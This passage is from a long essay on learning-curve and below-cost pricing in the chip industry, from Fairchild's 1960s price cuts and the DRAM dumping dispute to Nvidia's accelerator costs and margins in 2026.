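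If demand in the example is instead stronger and less elastic, a few firms leave, because the experienced firms can produce so much in the second period that the market has no room for everyone. The firms that leave planned to do so from the start, so they had no use for the learning and produced less in the first period. They broke even while the others lost money. Someone who saw only the price cut, the departures and the survivors' new profits might suspect predatory pricing, but no firm in the model is trying to drive out another.

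In this model, early losses are part of the cost of being in the industry, so accepting them doesn't take daring. A firm that refused to sell below cost would have no experience when prices fell. Fairchild's market in 1964 was less competitive than the model's, but Fairchild had many rivals, and Motorola was planning its own price cut that spring. Fairchild may therefore have had less choice about its prices than it does in the story of Noyce's bet.

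### A checklist

Six conditions affect whether a firm should sell below cost in the hope of learning. Steep learning and a large later market can partly make up for each other, because the rule multiplies them, but nothing makes up for being unable to make more units. The last column applies the conditions to Fairchild's 99-cent gates.

| Condition | In the worked example, selling below cost stops paying if | Fairchild's simple gates, 1964–65 |
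|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | the firm can make no more than 20 units at first | Probably met after yields rose in 1963 |
| Responsive demand | a lower price attracts no new buyers | Met once chips cost less than the loose parts |
| Steep learning | each early unit takes less than about 0.6 off later costs | Doubtful, as much of the saving came from process changes and cheap assembly |
| Learning the firm can keep | a rival reaches the same cost and competes the price down to it | Partly met, as rivals could copy epitaxy and move assembly abroad too |
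| A large later market | the later market is no larger than the first | Met for chips in general, less clearly for this ageing family |
| Money to cover the losses | the firm can't pay for the early losses | Met by profits on transistors and military chips |

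## Price wars, and what other chipmakers did

In 1964 Fairchild also cut the price of a newer kind of chip, this time targeting Signetics, the first company set up only to make integrated circuits. Four Fairchild engineers had founded Signetics in September 1961 with about $1 million that the investment bank Lehman Brothers raised. One of them, Lionel Kattner, explained in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Lionel Kattner* (2007) that several of Fairchild's founders had left by then, and nobody in the laboratory seemed to know what would follow the first chips.

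Signetics built its business on diode-transistor logic (DTL), a type of circuit computer designers already knew from building it out of separate parts. Fairchild's first chips tolerated less electrical noise, and many engineers were uncomfortable with them. Signetics announced its first DTL chips in March 1962, and Kattner remembered the company charging about $125 for a gate.

Fairchild responded with its own DTL line, the 930 family, which Kattner considered a copy of his company's products. Laws (2015), in *The Rise of TTL*, says the Fairchild chips were faster, had a smaller die, and sold for less than half the price of the Signetics ones. A smaller die is cheaper to make, so lower manufacturing costs may explain part of the price difference.

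Kattner thought gates ended up at perhaps $10, though he wasn't sure. He agreed with his interviewer's suggestion that both companies were losing money on every circuit at that price. He would have known this about Signetics, but he could only have guessed at Fairchild's costs.

Signetics had no transistor business to support it, and it laid off many of the people it had just hired. Corning Glass Works had bought 51% of the company for $2.25 million in November 1962, and now wanted more than 80% in return for more money. By Kattner's account, Corning first valued the shares at five cents each. He got up from the table, and two more days of talks raised the figure to 50 cents. Within a month, an official appraisal valued the shares at almost $4.

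Liddie's *Signetics Corporation Key Event Chronology* (2016) gives the company's revenue for each year. The table shows it next to Tilton's figures for all American chip sales.

| Year | Signetics revenue ($m) | All chip sales ($m) | Signetics revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.9 | 16 | 12% |
| 1964 | 4.9 | 41 | 12% |
| 1965 | 5.8 | 79 | 7% |
| 1966 | 12.6 | 148 | 9% |
| 1967 | 20.9 | 228 | 9% |
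| 1968 | 29.1 | 312 | 9% |

The damage shows up in 1965, when the industry's sales nearly doubled but Signetics grew by only 17%. The shares are slightly too high because Signetics also earned money from military research contracts. Still, its revenue never fell. If its average price halved in 1965, as the industry's seems to have done, it must have shipped more than twice as many circuits as in 1964. It also doubled its workforce that year. Kattner remembered that the company was soon profitable again, helped by new products and by sales to industrial customers of chips that had failed military tests.

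Accounts differ on why Fairchild cut its prices. Kattner was certain that it meant to destroy Signetics, and said Noyce had later admitted this, though Kattner had heard of the admission from Jay Last. Bill Welling, who ran chip marketing at Fairchild, told the Computer History Museum that his group made a deep price cut because Signetics had been "giving us a bad time in DTL". He said Chuck Harwood, a later president of Signetics, had told him the cut almost sank the company. *From tubes to chips*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a more calculated plan. It says Fairchild sold versions of the Signetics designs at half price because it expected its costs to fall below that price and the commercial market to grow, and that it also meant the cut as a warning. These motives are compatible, since the orders that would give Fairchild the production experience to lower its costs were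 the same ones that Signetics needed.

According to Laws, ten other manufacturers began making the 930 family, so Fairchild did not have the DTL market to itself. Fairchild remained the largest seller of integrated circuits through 1967, so the price cut may well have been profitable, but companies that had borne none of the early losses also benefited.

### Selling the same chip as everyone else

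Customers liked to have several suppliers for a part, so chipmakers copied each other's designs. According to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Charles (Chuck) Harwood* (2009), competing chips fitted the same socket, so customers chose by price. Chipmakers raised prices when demand was strong and cut them below "full standard cost" when it was weak, to keep their factories busy.

This kind of selling below cost has little to do with learning. Full standard cost includes a share of the overheads, so these were probably sales like the $60 one in the invented factory. A company can't keep selling this way for long, and when demand collapsed in 1970, Signetics's revenue fell by 17% and it cut its workforce by 43%.

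In 1969 a Fairchild sales manager complained to Business Week that customers held back their orders until the last minute to push prices down, because they assumed that was how the industry worked. Some makers never reached the profits that were supposed to follow the early losses. Westinghouse, which had once claimed to be among the largest companies in the industry, never made money on integrated circuits and stopped producing them in 1968. General Instrument led the market for MOS, a newer type of chip, but had yet to show a profit either.

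Manufacturing capacity, rather than price, decided some contests. Sylvania was early with transistor-transistor logic (TTL), a faster chip family that eventually replaced DTL, and computer companies competed for its chips. But Sylvania couldn't expand quickly enough to fill the orders, so customers went to TI, which had a comparable product and the factories to make it.

### Texas Instruments and pricing ahead of the curve

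TI turned what Fairchild had done case by case into a policy. According to SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, TI would use the learning curve to predict a new transistor's cost after 100,000 units from the actual cost of the first 1,000. It could then set a price that lost money at first, win the largest share of the market, and profit once volume rose. TI shared its data with the Boston Consulting Group, which published the theory in *Perspectives on Experience* and spread it to other industries.

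The method depends heavily on the learning rate. Suppose TI spends $10 to make a transistor after it has made the first 1,000, and sells it for $2.

| | 28% learning rate | 20% learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost after 100,000 units | $1.13 | $2.27 |
| Units made before cost falls to $2 | about 30,000 | about 150,000 |

A planner who assumed the commonly quoted learning rate of 28% would expect to pass break-even less than a third of the way to 100,000 units. If the true rate was 20%, as Irwin and Klenow later measured for memory chips, TI would still be losing money on the 100,000th unit.

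The method is less profitable for each firm when two firms use it. If a rival matches the $2 price and takes half of the orders, TI makes only 50,000 units. At a 28% learning rate, its cost is then $1.57, so it earns 43 cents on the last unit instead of the 87 cents it would earn at 100,000 units, and it sells half as many.

The policy's best-known advocate was Morris Chang, who ran TI's semiconductor business for much of the 1970s and favoured cutting prices on a regular schedule, whether or not customers pressed for it. In 1987 he founded TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for firms that only design them. A contract manufacturer is well placed to learn from volume because it runs different customers' designs through the same process, so its engineers can learn from every wafer.

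TI had its greatest success with TTL. In 1966 it introduced a cheap version in plastic packages for industrial buyers, and by 1975 it had more than half of a worldwide market that Laws puts at three quarters of a billion dollars. Charles Phipps, a TI marketing manager whom Laws quotes, recalled that the company had earlier taken major losses on integrated circuits and gone through five department heads in the first five years. TI's first TTL chips closely followed Sylvania's, and when Fairchild brought out more complex ones, TI copied most of them under its own part numbers.

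The results were worse in consumer products. TI released its first pocket calculator in 1972 for about $120, and within a few years simple models cost less than $20. Bowmar, a calculator maker that had bought its chips from TI, went bankrupt in 1975. TI then sold plastic digital watches for $20, and soon for $10. It left the watch business in 1981.

Part of the trouble was that most of a watch's price goes to things other than the chip, such as the case, battery, strap and shop's margin, which don't get much cheaper as a semiconductor factory gains experience. TI had also built up experience with red LED displays, which used so much power that the wearer had to press a button to see the time. Japanese companies were selling watches with liquid-crystal displays that stayed on, and customers preferred them.

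TI tried again with home computers and ended up in a price war with Commodore. Commodore was one of the calculator companies that TI's prices had hurt in the 1970s, and it had since bought its own chipmaker. TI lost several hundred million dollars on home computers in 1983 and left the market that autumn.

### Intel starts high

Fairchild did not always price low. In 1965 it introduced the 709, an amplifier on a chip, at around $80. Welling remembered that it was an instant success and that Fairchild couldn't keep up with orders. In February 1966, when the company cleared the backlog, his group sold about $1 million of amplifiers and similar chips at a gross profit of 92%. Fairchild was already selling every 709 it could make, so a lower price would not have given it more production experience.

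Intel, Noyce and Moore's next company, usually tried to be first with a new type of chip, charged a high price while it was the only supplier, and moved its engineers to the next one as rivals arrived. Its 8080 microprocessor cost $360 when it came out in 1974. A brand-new chip often fails two of the conditions for selling below cost, because the factory can't yet make many and the first customers will pay high prices. If rivals will soon copy both the design and the process, there is also less to gain from being the most experienced maker.

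The evidence that Intel left markets by design is weaker. Intel bought a digital watch company, Microma, in 1972 and sold it a few years later after losing about $15 million. Intel also created the market for DRAM, the memory chips that Irwin and Klenow studied, and had over 80% of sales in the mid-1970s. Its share fell to about 1% by 1984, but it kept making DRAMs until 1985, several years after a company following a plan would have left. By then the business was losing a great deal of money.

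### The DRAM dispute

Japanese firms had taken the lead in DRAM, and American companies accused them of doing so by selling below cost. Pozdena (1987), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reported that Japan's share of combined American and Japanese semiconductor production rose from 33% in 1971 to over 50% in 1982. In 1986 the American industry and government brought three major complaints about Japanese prices to the US International Trade Commission.

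Dumping means selling abroad for less than the home price or the cost of production. In dumping cases in the 1980s, American officials calculated the cost by adding up materials, labour and overheads, plus a profit of at least 8%. In the invented factory's early month, the unit cost was $92, so any export price below about $99 would have counted as dumping. The calculation left out the later fall in unit cost to $11, once the factory's yield improved.

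Defenders of the Japanese firms said they were forward pricing, as Fairchild and TI had done. Pozdena noted that learning could explain prices below current cost, but that any chipmaker could use the strategy. American companies therefore argued that Japanese chipmakers could better afford it, because they belonged to large conglomerates that would carry them through the early losses and because the Ministry of International Trade and Industry and the banks subsidised them. Others replied that the military had supported the American industry too.

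Pozdena looked for signs of anti-competitive behaviour in data on DRAMs and on American and Japanese chip factories. He found that experience and scale both lowered costs significantly. No company had an excessive share of the market, but the companies' positions changed less than he would have expected under free competition. This could have happened because companies were pricing to keep others out, or because the early leaders simply had lower costs. He found only weak evidence that Japanese factories were cheaper to run than American ones, and concluded that the evidence of anti-competitive behaviour was also weak.

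His article also helps explain why chipmakers worry about losing a market even temporarily. Before a company sells its first chip, it has to pay for design, masks and prototypes, which could cost $100 million for a new microprocessor. It gets almost none of this back if it fails. A company that has left a market therefore hesitates to return, which gives the remaining companies some room to raise prices.

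In a 1986 agreement, Japan promised to monitor the prices of exported chips, and the United States suspended its dumping cases and set minimum prices for each Japanese maker based on that maker's costs. In a side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's hope of winning 20% of the Japanese market within five years. In 1987 the United States declared that Japan had broken the agreement and put 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

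The price floors stopped Japanese firms from passing on savings they expected to make later. DRAM prices rose sharply in 1988, when demand was strong, and American computer makers had to pay the higher prices. Most American chipmakers had left the DRAM business by then, so much of the extra profit went to the Japanese companies the agreement was meant to restrain. The high prices also helped Samsung and other Korean makers establish themselves.

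### Learning or predation

American competition law requires more proof than dumping law does. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), a case about cigarettes, the US Supreme Court held that a company alleging predatory pricing must prove that its rival priced below an appropriate measure of cost and had a real prospect of recouping the losses later by charging more than a competitive price. The court didn't settle which measure of cost to use.

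Signetics would have struggled to win under these rules. Nobody has produced a figure for what Fairchild's DTL chips cost to make, and with ten other companies making them, Fairchild had little chance of raising the price afterwards. In 1986 the Supreme Court had used similar reasoning to side with Japanese television makers, whose American competitors accused them of conspiring to sell below cost for some twenty years. The court doubted that anyone would accept losses for so long with no sign of a monopoly at the end.

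Learning makes both tests less reliable. The single firm in the earlier worked example charged 60 for something that cost 80 to make, and later charged 70 for something that cost 40. It sold below cost and then recouped the loss at a monopoly price, even though it had no rival to drive out. A firm with no competitors to injure can't be liable under *Brooke Group*, but if it had one weak competitor, the same prices would look like predation. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) makes this point about wide-body aircraft, where an early low price speeds up a manufacturer's learning and also deprives its rivals of experience.

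Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov (2014), in *The Economics of Predation*, try to separate the two effects. In their model, two firms compete for customers who arrive one at a time. The firm that makes a sale gains experience, which lowers the cost of its next unit. After each round, a firm may quit if it can get enough for its assets, and a newcomer may take an empty place. A firm has two reasons to charge less than the price that would maximize its current profit. Making the sale moves it down its own learning curve (the advantage-building motive) and stops its rival from doing the same (the advantage-denying motive).

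The first motive seems to fit the 99-cent gate, which competed mostly with individual transistors. Both motives apply to the DTL chips, since every order Fairchild won gave it manufacturing experience and kept Signetics from gaining it.

Each motive works partly by making the rival more likely to quit, and most definitions of predation focus on that part. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2020) turns two earlier definitions into tests of whether a price would still be worth charging if it didn't affect the chance of the rival's exit. Here are two invented cases in which a firm loses $20 to win one more sale.

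| Value to the firm of one more sale | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the sale itself | −$20 | −$20 |
| Lower costs on its own later units | +$12 | +$22 |
| A less experienced rival to compete with | +$5 | +$5 |
| A better chance that the rival quits | +$6 | +$6 |
| Total | +$3 | +$13 |
| Total without the rival's exit | −$3 | +$7 |

Both firms gain from the sale, but Firm A gains only because its rival may quit, so by this standard only Firm A's price is predatory. A stricter regulator could count only today's profit, and would then object to both prices.

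Such a test requires information that even the firm may not have. Corrigan couldn't get good cost data at Fairchild, let alone an estimate of how much another sale would save the next year. The economists say antitrust authorities and courts have not yet agreed on a simple standard.

Some scholars have argued that predatory pricing is almost never rational, but in the 2014 model, low prices followed by a less competitive market came about routinely, under ordinary assumptions about costs and demand. Often the same market could also settle into much less aggressive pricing. The outcome depended on what the firms expected, because a firm that thinks it can drive out a rival sets prices low enough to do it. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) reports something similar from simulated markets in which three software agents learned to set prices by trial and error. An agent with a large enough cost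 advantage learned to push out one or both of the others.

Banning the behaviour can hurt buyers. When Besanko and colleagues made the firms in their model ignore every predatory incentive, broadly defined, the market became less concentrated and prices were lower in the long run. But the firms also competed less for early sales, so early customers paid more, sometimes much more. Under narrower definitions, both the benefits and the harms were smaller. In the 2020 paper's example, the tests hurt consumers at least in the short run.

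A rule against Fairchild's 1964 DTL price cut would have prevented the layoffs at Signetics and perhaps let its founders keep their stake. But computer makers would have paid more for logic chips that year, and the price cut didn't leave them with fewer suppliers afterwards.

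## What AI accelerators cost and what they sell for

Nvidia, the leading designer of accelerators (the chips that run AI models), sells its products for about four times what they cost to make. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, with $107.6 billion coming from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, was 74.8%. The goods therefore cost about $29 billion, and Nvidia could have cut all its prices by 70% and still covered this cost.

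Whether Fairchild lost money on a 99-cent chip depended on which costs people counted. Nvidia is profitable either way. Its research, salaries and other operating expenses came to $9.2 billion in the same quarter, and adding them brings its total cost to about $38 billion, a third of revenue.

Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip. It forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Colette Kress, the finance chief and then also interim chief executive, put that quarter's gross margin at 71–72% and called it the low point, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), an account of the earnings call by the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. Nvidia forecasts 72–73% for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive five days before the call, had warned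 investors in August. He reset their expectations after the company absorbed cost increases (Moriarty, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'*).

Memory is the main cause. Nvidia said in August that memory chip prices kept rising faster than expected, according to the Chinese technology news item *英伟达：伴随产品涨价落地与新一代高毛利产品放量，2028财年毛利率将修复至72%-73%* (钛媒体). It said its margin would recover in fiscal 2028, once price rises took effect and newer, more profitable products sold in volume. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also links a revised pricing strategy for fiscal 2028 to rising costs. The investor newsletter streetsignal (2026) passed on reports that many AI servers shipping early in 2027 would cost over 15% more, including servers with Nvidia's older Blackwell chips and its new Rubin chips. A newsletter is weak evidence for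 the size of the increase, but Nvidia itself has said that prices are going up.

Nvidia's margin can fall while its profit on each chip stays the same. Suppose it sells a chip for $100 that costs $25. If memory raises the cost to $30 and Nvidia adds the same $5 to the price, it still earns $75, but its margin falls from 75% to 71.4% (75 ÷ 105), which is within the forecast for the next quarter. To get back to 72.5%, it would have to charge about $109, or $9 more for $5 of extra cost. So the fiscal 2028 forecast could mean that Nvidia plans to raise prices by more than its costs rise, though a shift towards more profitable products would have the same effect.

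### The parts of a B200

The most detailed public estimate of what an accelerator costs to make is *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Nvidia designs the B200, which belongs to its Blackwell generation. TSMC makes the chip's two processor dies and packages them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor.

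| Part | Estimated cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| HBM (192 gigabytes) | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Dies and memory lost in failed packages | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor dies | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, final assembly and testing | about $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |
| Selling price | $30,000–40,000 | |

The last $500 is what remains after subtracting the other items from the total.

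The processor dies follow the same arithmetic as Fairchild's. Epoch AI assumes that a finished wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60% of its dies work. If the wafer has room for 63 dies, a good one costs

$17,000 ÷ (63 × 0.6) ≈ $450,

and a B200 needs two. Fairchild's first wafers had about 70 sites, but each of these dies has nearly three times the area of one of those whole wafers.

Packaging is riskier than it was when a worker sealed a cheap die in a metal can. If TSMC's packaging step fails, nobody can recover the dies or the memory inside. With $3,800 of parts in each package and one package in five failing, the parts for each good chip cost $3,800 ÷ 0.8 = $4,750, which is $950 more than the parts inside it. Epoch AI is least sure of this added cost and gives a range of $420 to $1,700.

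When Nvidia announced the chip, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated a similar total cost, about $6,000. Tom's Hardware reported that estimate and the interview from which the selling price comes, in which Huang said a Blackwell chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Huang later clarified that the price would vary because Nvidia prefers to sell whole systems. Even so, the conclusion that the chip sells for well above its cost is fairly safe. Its gross margin is 79% at $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. If the true cost were $2,000 higher and the price only $30,000, the margin would still be 72%.

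### Why the company's margin is lower than the chip's

Most of Nvidia's customers don't buy a bare chip. They buy boards, servers or racks that also contain networking gear, ordinary processors and cooling, and Nvidia probably adds a smaller markup to those. Suppose it sells a $35,000 chip together with $10,000 of other equipment that costs it $5,500. The chip alone has a margin of 82%. The whole sale brings in $45,000 and costs $11,900, for a margin of 74%. (The figures for the other equipment are invented.)

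Nvidia's gross margin also includes costs that don't come from the chips it sold. After the United States restricted exports in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 chips, which it had designed for China. The write-off lowered the quarter's gross margin but didn't change the cost of making a B200. The company-wide margin also includes products outside data centres, which bring in about 7% of revenue and have their own margins.

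Both margins leave out the cost of designing the chip, writing its software and paying the sales force. The chip's own margin is the relevant one for pricing an extra unit, and it leaves Nvidia far more room to cut the price than the company-wide margin does.

### Scarce memory and impatient buyers

With markups this large, a competitor would normally make more chips and charge less. One obstacle is that every competitor needs the same few components. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of these components went into accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2025.

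| Component | All four designers, 2025 | Nvidia alone, 2024 | Nvidia alone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | 46% | 69% |
| TSMC's advanced packaging | about 87% | 53% | 59% |
| Advanced processor wafers | about 10% | 5% | 7% |

Wafers were the least scarce of the three. TSMC and its few rivals use most of their advanced capacity for phones and computers, and Apple alone probably took more of the newest type of wafer than all four accelerator designers together. An accelerator designer that wanted more could in principle outbid a phone maker.

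Packaging was the scarcest component at first. The four designers used 98% of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025. TSMC then raised that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 within a year, and the designers' share fell to around 85%. Industry analysts expected capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026.

HBM supply, by contrast, became extremely tight in the second half of 2025. Each new accelerator carries more HBM. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, and its Blackwell successors, the B200 and B300, have 192 and 288. Epoch AI's estimates end in 2025, but memory prices have kept climbing since, which suggests that the shortage has continued.

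Nvidia also had $390 billion of purchase commitments at the end of October, more than three years of direct costs at its current rate. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. A rival may design a better chip and still find that Nvidia has already reserved the memory needed to make it. If demand collapses, though, Nvidia could have to pay for components it can't use.

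Kerravala, a technology analyst, argues that Nvidia's advantage lies in the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, and was never in the chips themselves. A customer training a large model needs thousands of accelerators to work as one machine, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. Engineers have also spent years writing programs for Nvidia's software. Moving those programs to another chip takes time, so a cheaper chip has to save the customer enough money to justify the move.

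Delays cost these buyers a lot of money. Suppose, using invented figures, that an accelerator costs $40,000 and earns $3 an hour in rent. Each month's delay costs its owner about $2,200 in lost rent. The owner can't earn that back later, because newer chips will replace the accelerator at about the same date whenever it arrives. A 10% discount saves $4,000, so it isn't worth waiting even two extra months for.

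The largest cloud companies seem to be in a hurry. They put Rubin systems into service in about a month, half the time Blackwell systems took. According to Kress, the cloud industry's backlog of signed but unfulfilled orders grew from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. A cloud company with signed contracts and too few machines has little reason to hold out for a lower price.

### Chip prices and rents in 2026

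Each generation has cost more than the last. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would charge the largest cloud companies $55,000 for each Rubin accelerator and about $7.8 million for a rack of 72, Tom's Hardware reports. The previous rack cost about $4 million. The accelerators in the new rack cost almost $4 million, 57% more than those in the old one, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. That implies the price of each accelerator rose from about $35,000 to $55,000. A Rubin chip is also faster, so a given amount of computing may still have become cheaper.

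Another investment bank, Bernstein, expects the rack to cost $9.1 million. Zafar reports in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* that the bank thinks the newest HBM could reach $53 a gigabyte in 2027 and that Nvidia will pass the cost on. Epoch AI used about $15 a gigabyte in its cost estimate for the B200. A Rubin accelerator has 288 gigabytes, so its memory would cost about $15,300 at Bernstein's price, more than twice what an entire B200 costs to make.

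Rubin may therefore be less profitable than the B200 as a single chip. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* gives an estimated cost of $38,902 for a module with two Rubin accelerators and one ordinary processor, including $24,297 for memory. At Morgan Stanley's prices, the module would sell for $115,000, a margin of 66%. This margin is rough because the costs and prices come from different estimators. Morgan Stanley also attributes about $2 million of the rack's price to memory, more than double what the module estimate implies. Some of the gap could be because rack buyers pay more for memory than Nvidia does.

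Many AI companies rent accelerators by the hour instead of buying them. Kress told investors that rents were rising for every generation, although rents for old chips ought to fall as better ones arrive. Customers had renewed multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

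Nvidia wants investors to believe that its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes the largest increase at renewal, so the typical one may be much smaller. Rent would also rise sharply at renewal if the old contract was signed when rents were low. But any increase for a chip two generations old is unusual, and it fits the other signs of a shortage.

Kress said that tokens, the fragments of text that the chips produce and AI companies charge for, had become almost 60% cheaper since May. A chip would have to produce about two and a half times as many tokens to earn as much as before. Better software and smaller models can account for some of that increase, and some AI companies may be accepting losses. Kress argued that cheaper tokens had increased use so much that customers needed more chips. If so, demand for tokens has a price elasticity above 1, as demand for integrated circuits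 did in the 1960s, but Nvidia's customers are cutting their prices while Nvidia's own prices rise.

### How long the margins could last

The first argument against Nvidia's gross margins is that they are unusually high. *Are Nvidia's 70+% Gross Margins An Opportunity For Other VC-Backed Firms?* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article in which Dan Gallagher compared them with the margins of other companies that design chips and outsource the manufacturing. AMD, Qualcomm and Marvell had gross margins in the low 50s, in percent. Nvidia had averaged about 62% in the five years before AI demand took off in 2023.

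A rival that accepted a 52% margin could sell a chip that costs $6,400 to make for about $13,300, well under half of what Nvidia charges for a B200. If Nvidia's margin fell back to 62% while its costs stayed the same, its prices would fall by about a third. But AMD told investors that it would raise its operating margin from 22% to over 35% within three to five years, which is hard to do during a price war.

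Large customers can also design their own chips. Google uses its tensor processing units (TPUs) and was reportedly preparing to sell them to other companies, perhaps including Meta, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Suppose a customer can get a chip as good as the B200 for $12,800, twice what the parts cost, instead of paying Nvidia $35,000. It saves $22,200 per chip, so it recovers a $500 million design cost after about 22,500 chips. (The design cost and the $12,800 price are invented.) Epoch AI estimates that Amazon received 335,000 Trainium chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 210,000 in the first. At that volume, even a much worse chip could save enough to cover its design cost.

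Gallagher predicted in December 2025 that Nvidia's margins would only get harder to keep. So far competitors have done little visible damage to them. Nvidia's gross margin in the latest quarter was 1.4 percentage points higher than a year before, and its revenue had doubled. Google, Amazon and AMD together roughly doubled their spending on HBM in 2025, but Nvidia nearly tripled its own, from about $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion. Nvidia's larger share of HBM came partly from putting more memory in each chip and partly from American export rules that kept HBM out of China, so it only partly reflects who was winning customers. But with the HBM they had, the others could not have taken over much of Nvidia's business, even if customers had wanted them to.

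Suppliers are the more immediate threat to Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI estimates that memory grew from 52% of spending on accelerator components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Total component spending rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about two-thirds of the increase. If memory makers keep raising prices, Nvidia's margin could shrink even as its customers pay more.

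Nvidia's forecasts assume that it can mostly keep its position against competitors. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said she was confident in the company's pricing but didn't rule out adjusting prices if competition required it. Nvidia plans a new generation each year, with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028, so a rival has to undercut a product that Nvidia is about to replace.

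Nvidia's margins look likely to stay above 70% as long as HBM stays scarce, probably through 2027. After that, pressure on margins seems most likely to come from customers with their own chips, because they already buy in enormous quantities and don't need to persuade anyone else to switch. A return to 62% would still leave Nvidia more profitable than most chip designers and far from selling below cost.

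### Whether a price cut would sell more chips

In the earlier worked example, a firm that could make only a few units at first did best to charge a high price, because a lower one would not have given it any more output to learn from. Nvidia is in much the same position. If it had charged 10% less on its data-centre sales in the latest quarter, it would have given up about $10.8 billion. Starting from a 75% margin, it would have needed to sell 15% more chips to make up the lost profit. Those chips would have needed 15% more HBM, and accelerator designers were already taking nearly all that the memory makers produced. Nvidia could have outbid its rivals for memory, but that would have raised the price it paid too.

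Nvidia has to choose among buyers, which also suggests that customers want more chips than it can supply. Kress said that Nvidia charges customers uniform prices and gives priority to those whose sites are ready and whose funding is in place. Nvidia doesn't publish its prices, so her claim about them is hard to check, and Gallagher wrote that they generally vary among major customers. Even if they do, rising rents mean that some buyers would have paid more.

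Most of the benefit of a price cut would go to the large cloud companies, which bought about $60 billion of the quarter's data-centre products. They would have little reason to pass it on, because rents depend on the supply of accelerators and the demand for them, and a price cut would change neither in the short run. AI companies that buy their own machines would save money, but those that rent would pay about what they pay now.

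A lower price might sell more chips in a few cases. Some cloud companies have sites ready but can't raise enough money, and a cheaper chip would let them buy more. But while supply is short, each extra chip they bought would be one that another customer didn't get. AMD, however, had seen weaker demand than expected for its MI325X accelerator, and its stock of finished products of all kinds doubled during 2025. A discount could have sold some of those accelerators without using any new memory. Nvidia also had unsold stock at the end of 2025, about 700,000 H200 chips, but it was waiting for permission to export them to China, and a lower price would not have sold them any sooner.

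Over several years, a lower price could attract more orders, and suppliers might build more factories to meet them. Nvidia already gets suppliers to expand by promising to buy $390 billion of components, without giving up any revenue. A price cut would start to increase sales once memory makers and TSMC could supply more than customers wanted at the current price, provided that customers also had the buildings and electricity to use the extra chips.

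## Whether making more accelerators makes them cheaper

Fairchild's price cuts made most sense if making more chips lowered the cost of each one. Nvidia's output has grown enormously without any price cut, so if making more accelerators lowers the cost of each one, the effect should be visible by now.

The price of a single accelerator has risen. Rubin chips cost the largest cloud companies an estimated $55,000 each in 2026, against about $35,000 for the previous generation. But a newer chip does far more work, and the cost of a given amount of computing has fallen quickly. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the accelerators sold by the money buyers spent on them. The computing a dollar bought grew by about 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years.

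| Accelerator | Bought in | Computing per dollar (H100 in late 2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | about 0.06 |
| Nvidia H100 | early 2023 | 0.80 |
| Nvidia H100 | late 2025 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia GB200 | late 2025 | 1.76 |
| Nvidia GB300 | late 2025 | 2.33 |
| Google TPU v6e | late 2025 | 5.88 |

The GB200 and GB300 are Blackwell chips that Nvidia pairs with its own CPU. A GB300 costs about 5.5 times what a P100 did at its launch, but it does about 200 times as much computing, or 37 times as much per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a gain of about 49% a year in computing per dollar. Google's chip looks so cheap partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which doesn't include a margin like Nvidia's.

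PC Gamer's *Jen-Hsun reckons Nvidia has driven the 'cost of computing down'* reports a much bigger claim from Huang, that the marginal cost of computing fell a million-fold over 20 years. That would mean it halved every year, and he didn't show his calculation. The article's own comparison, between a $499 graphics card from 2005 and a recent $299 one, gives a fall of about 4,000-fold.

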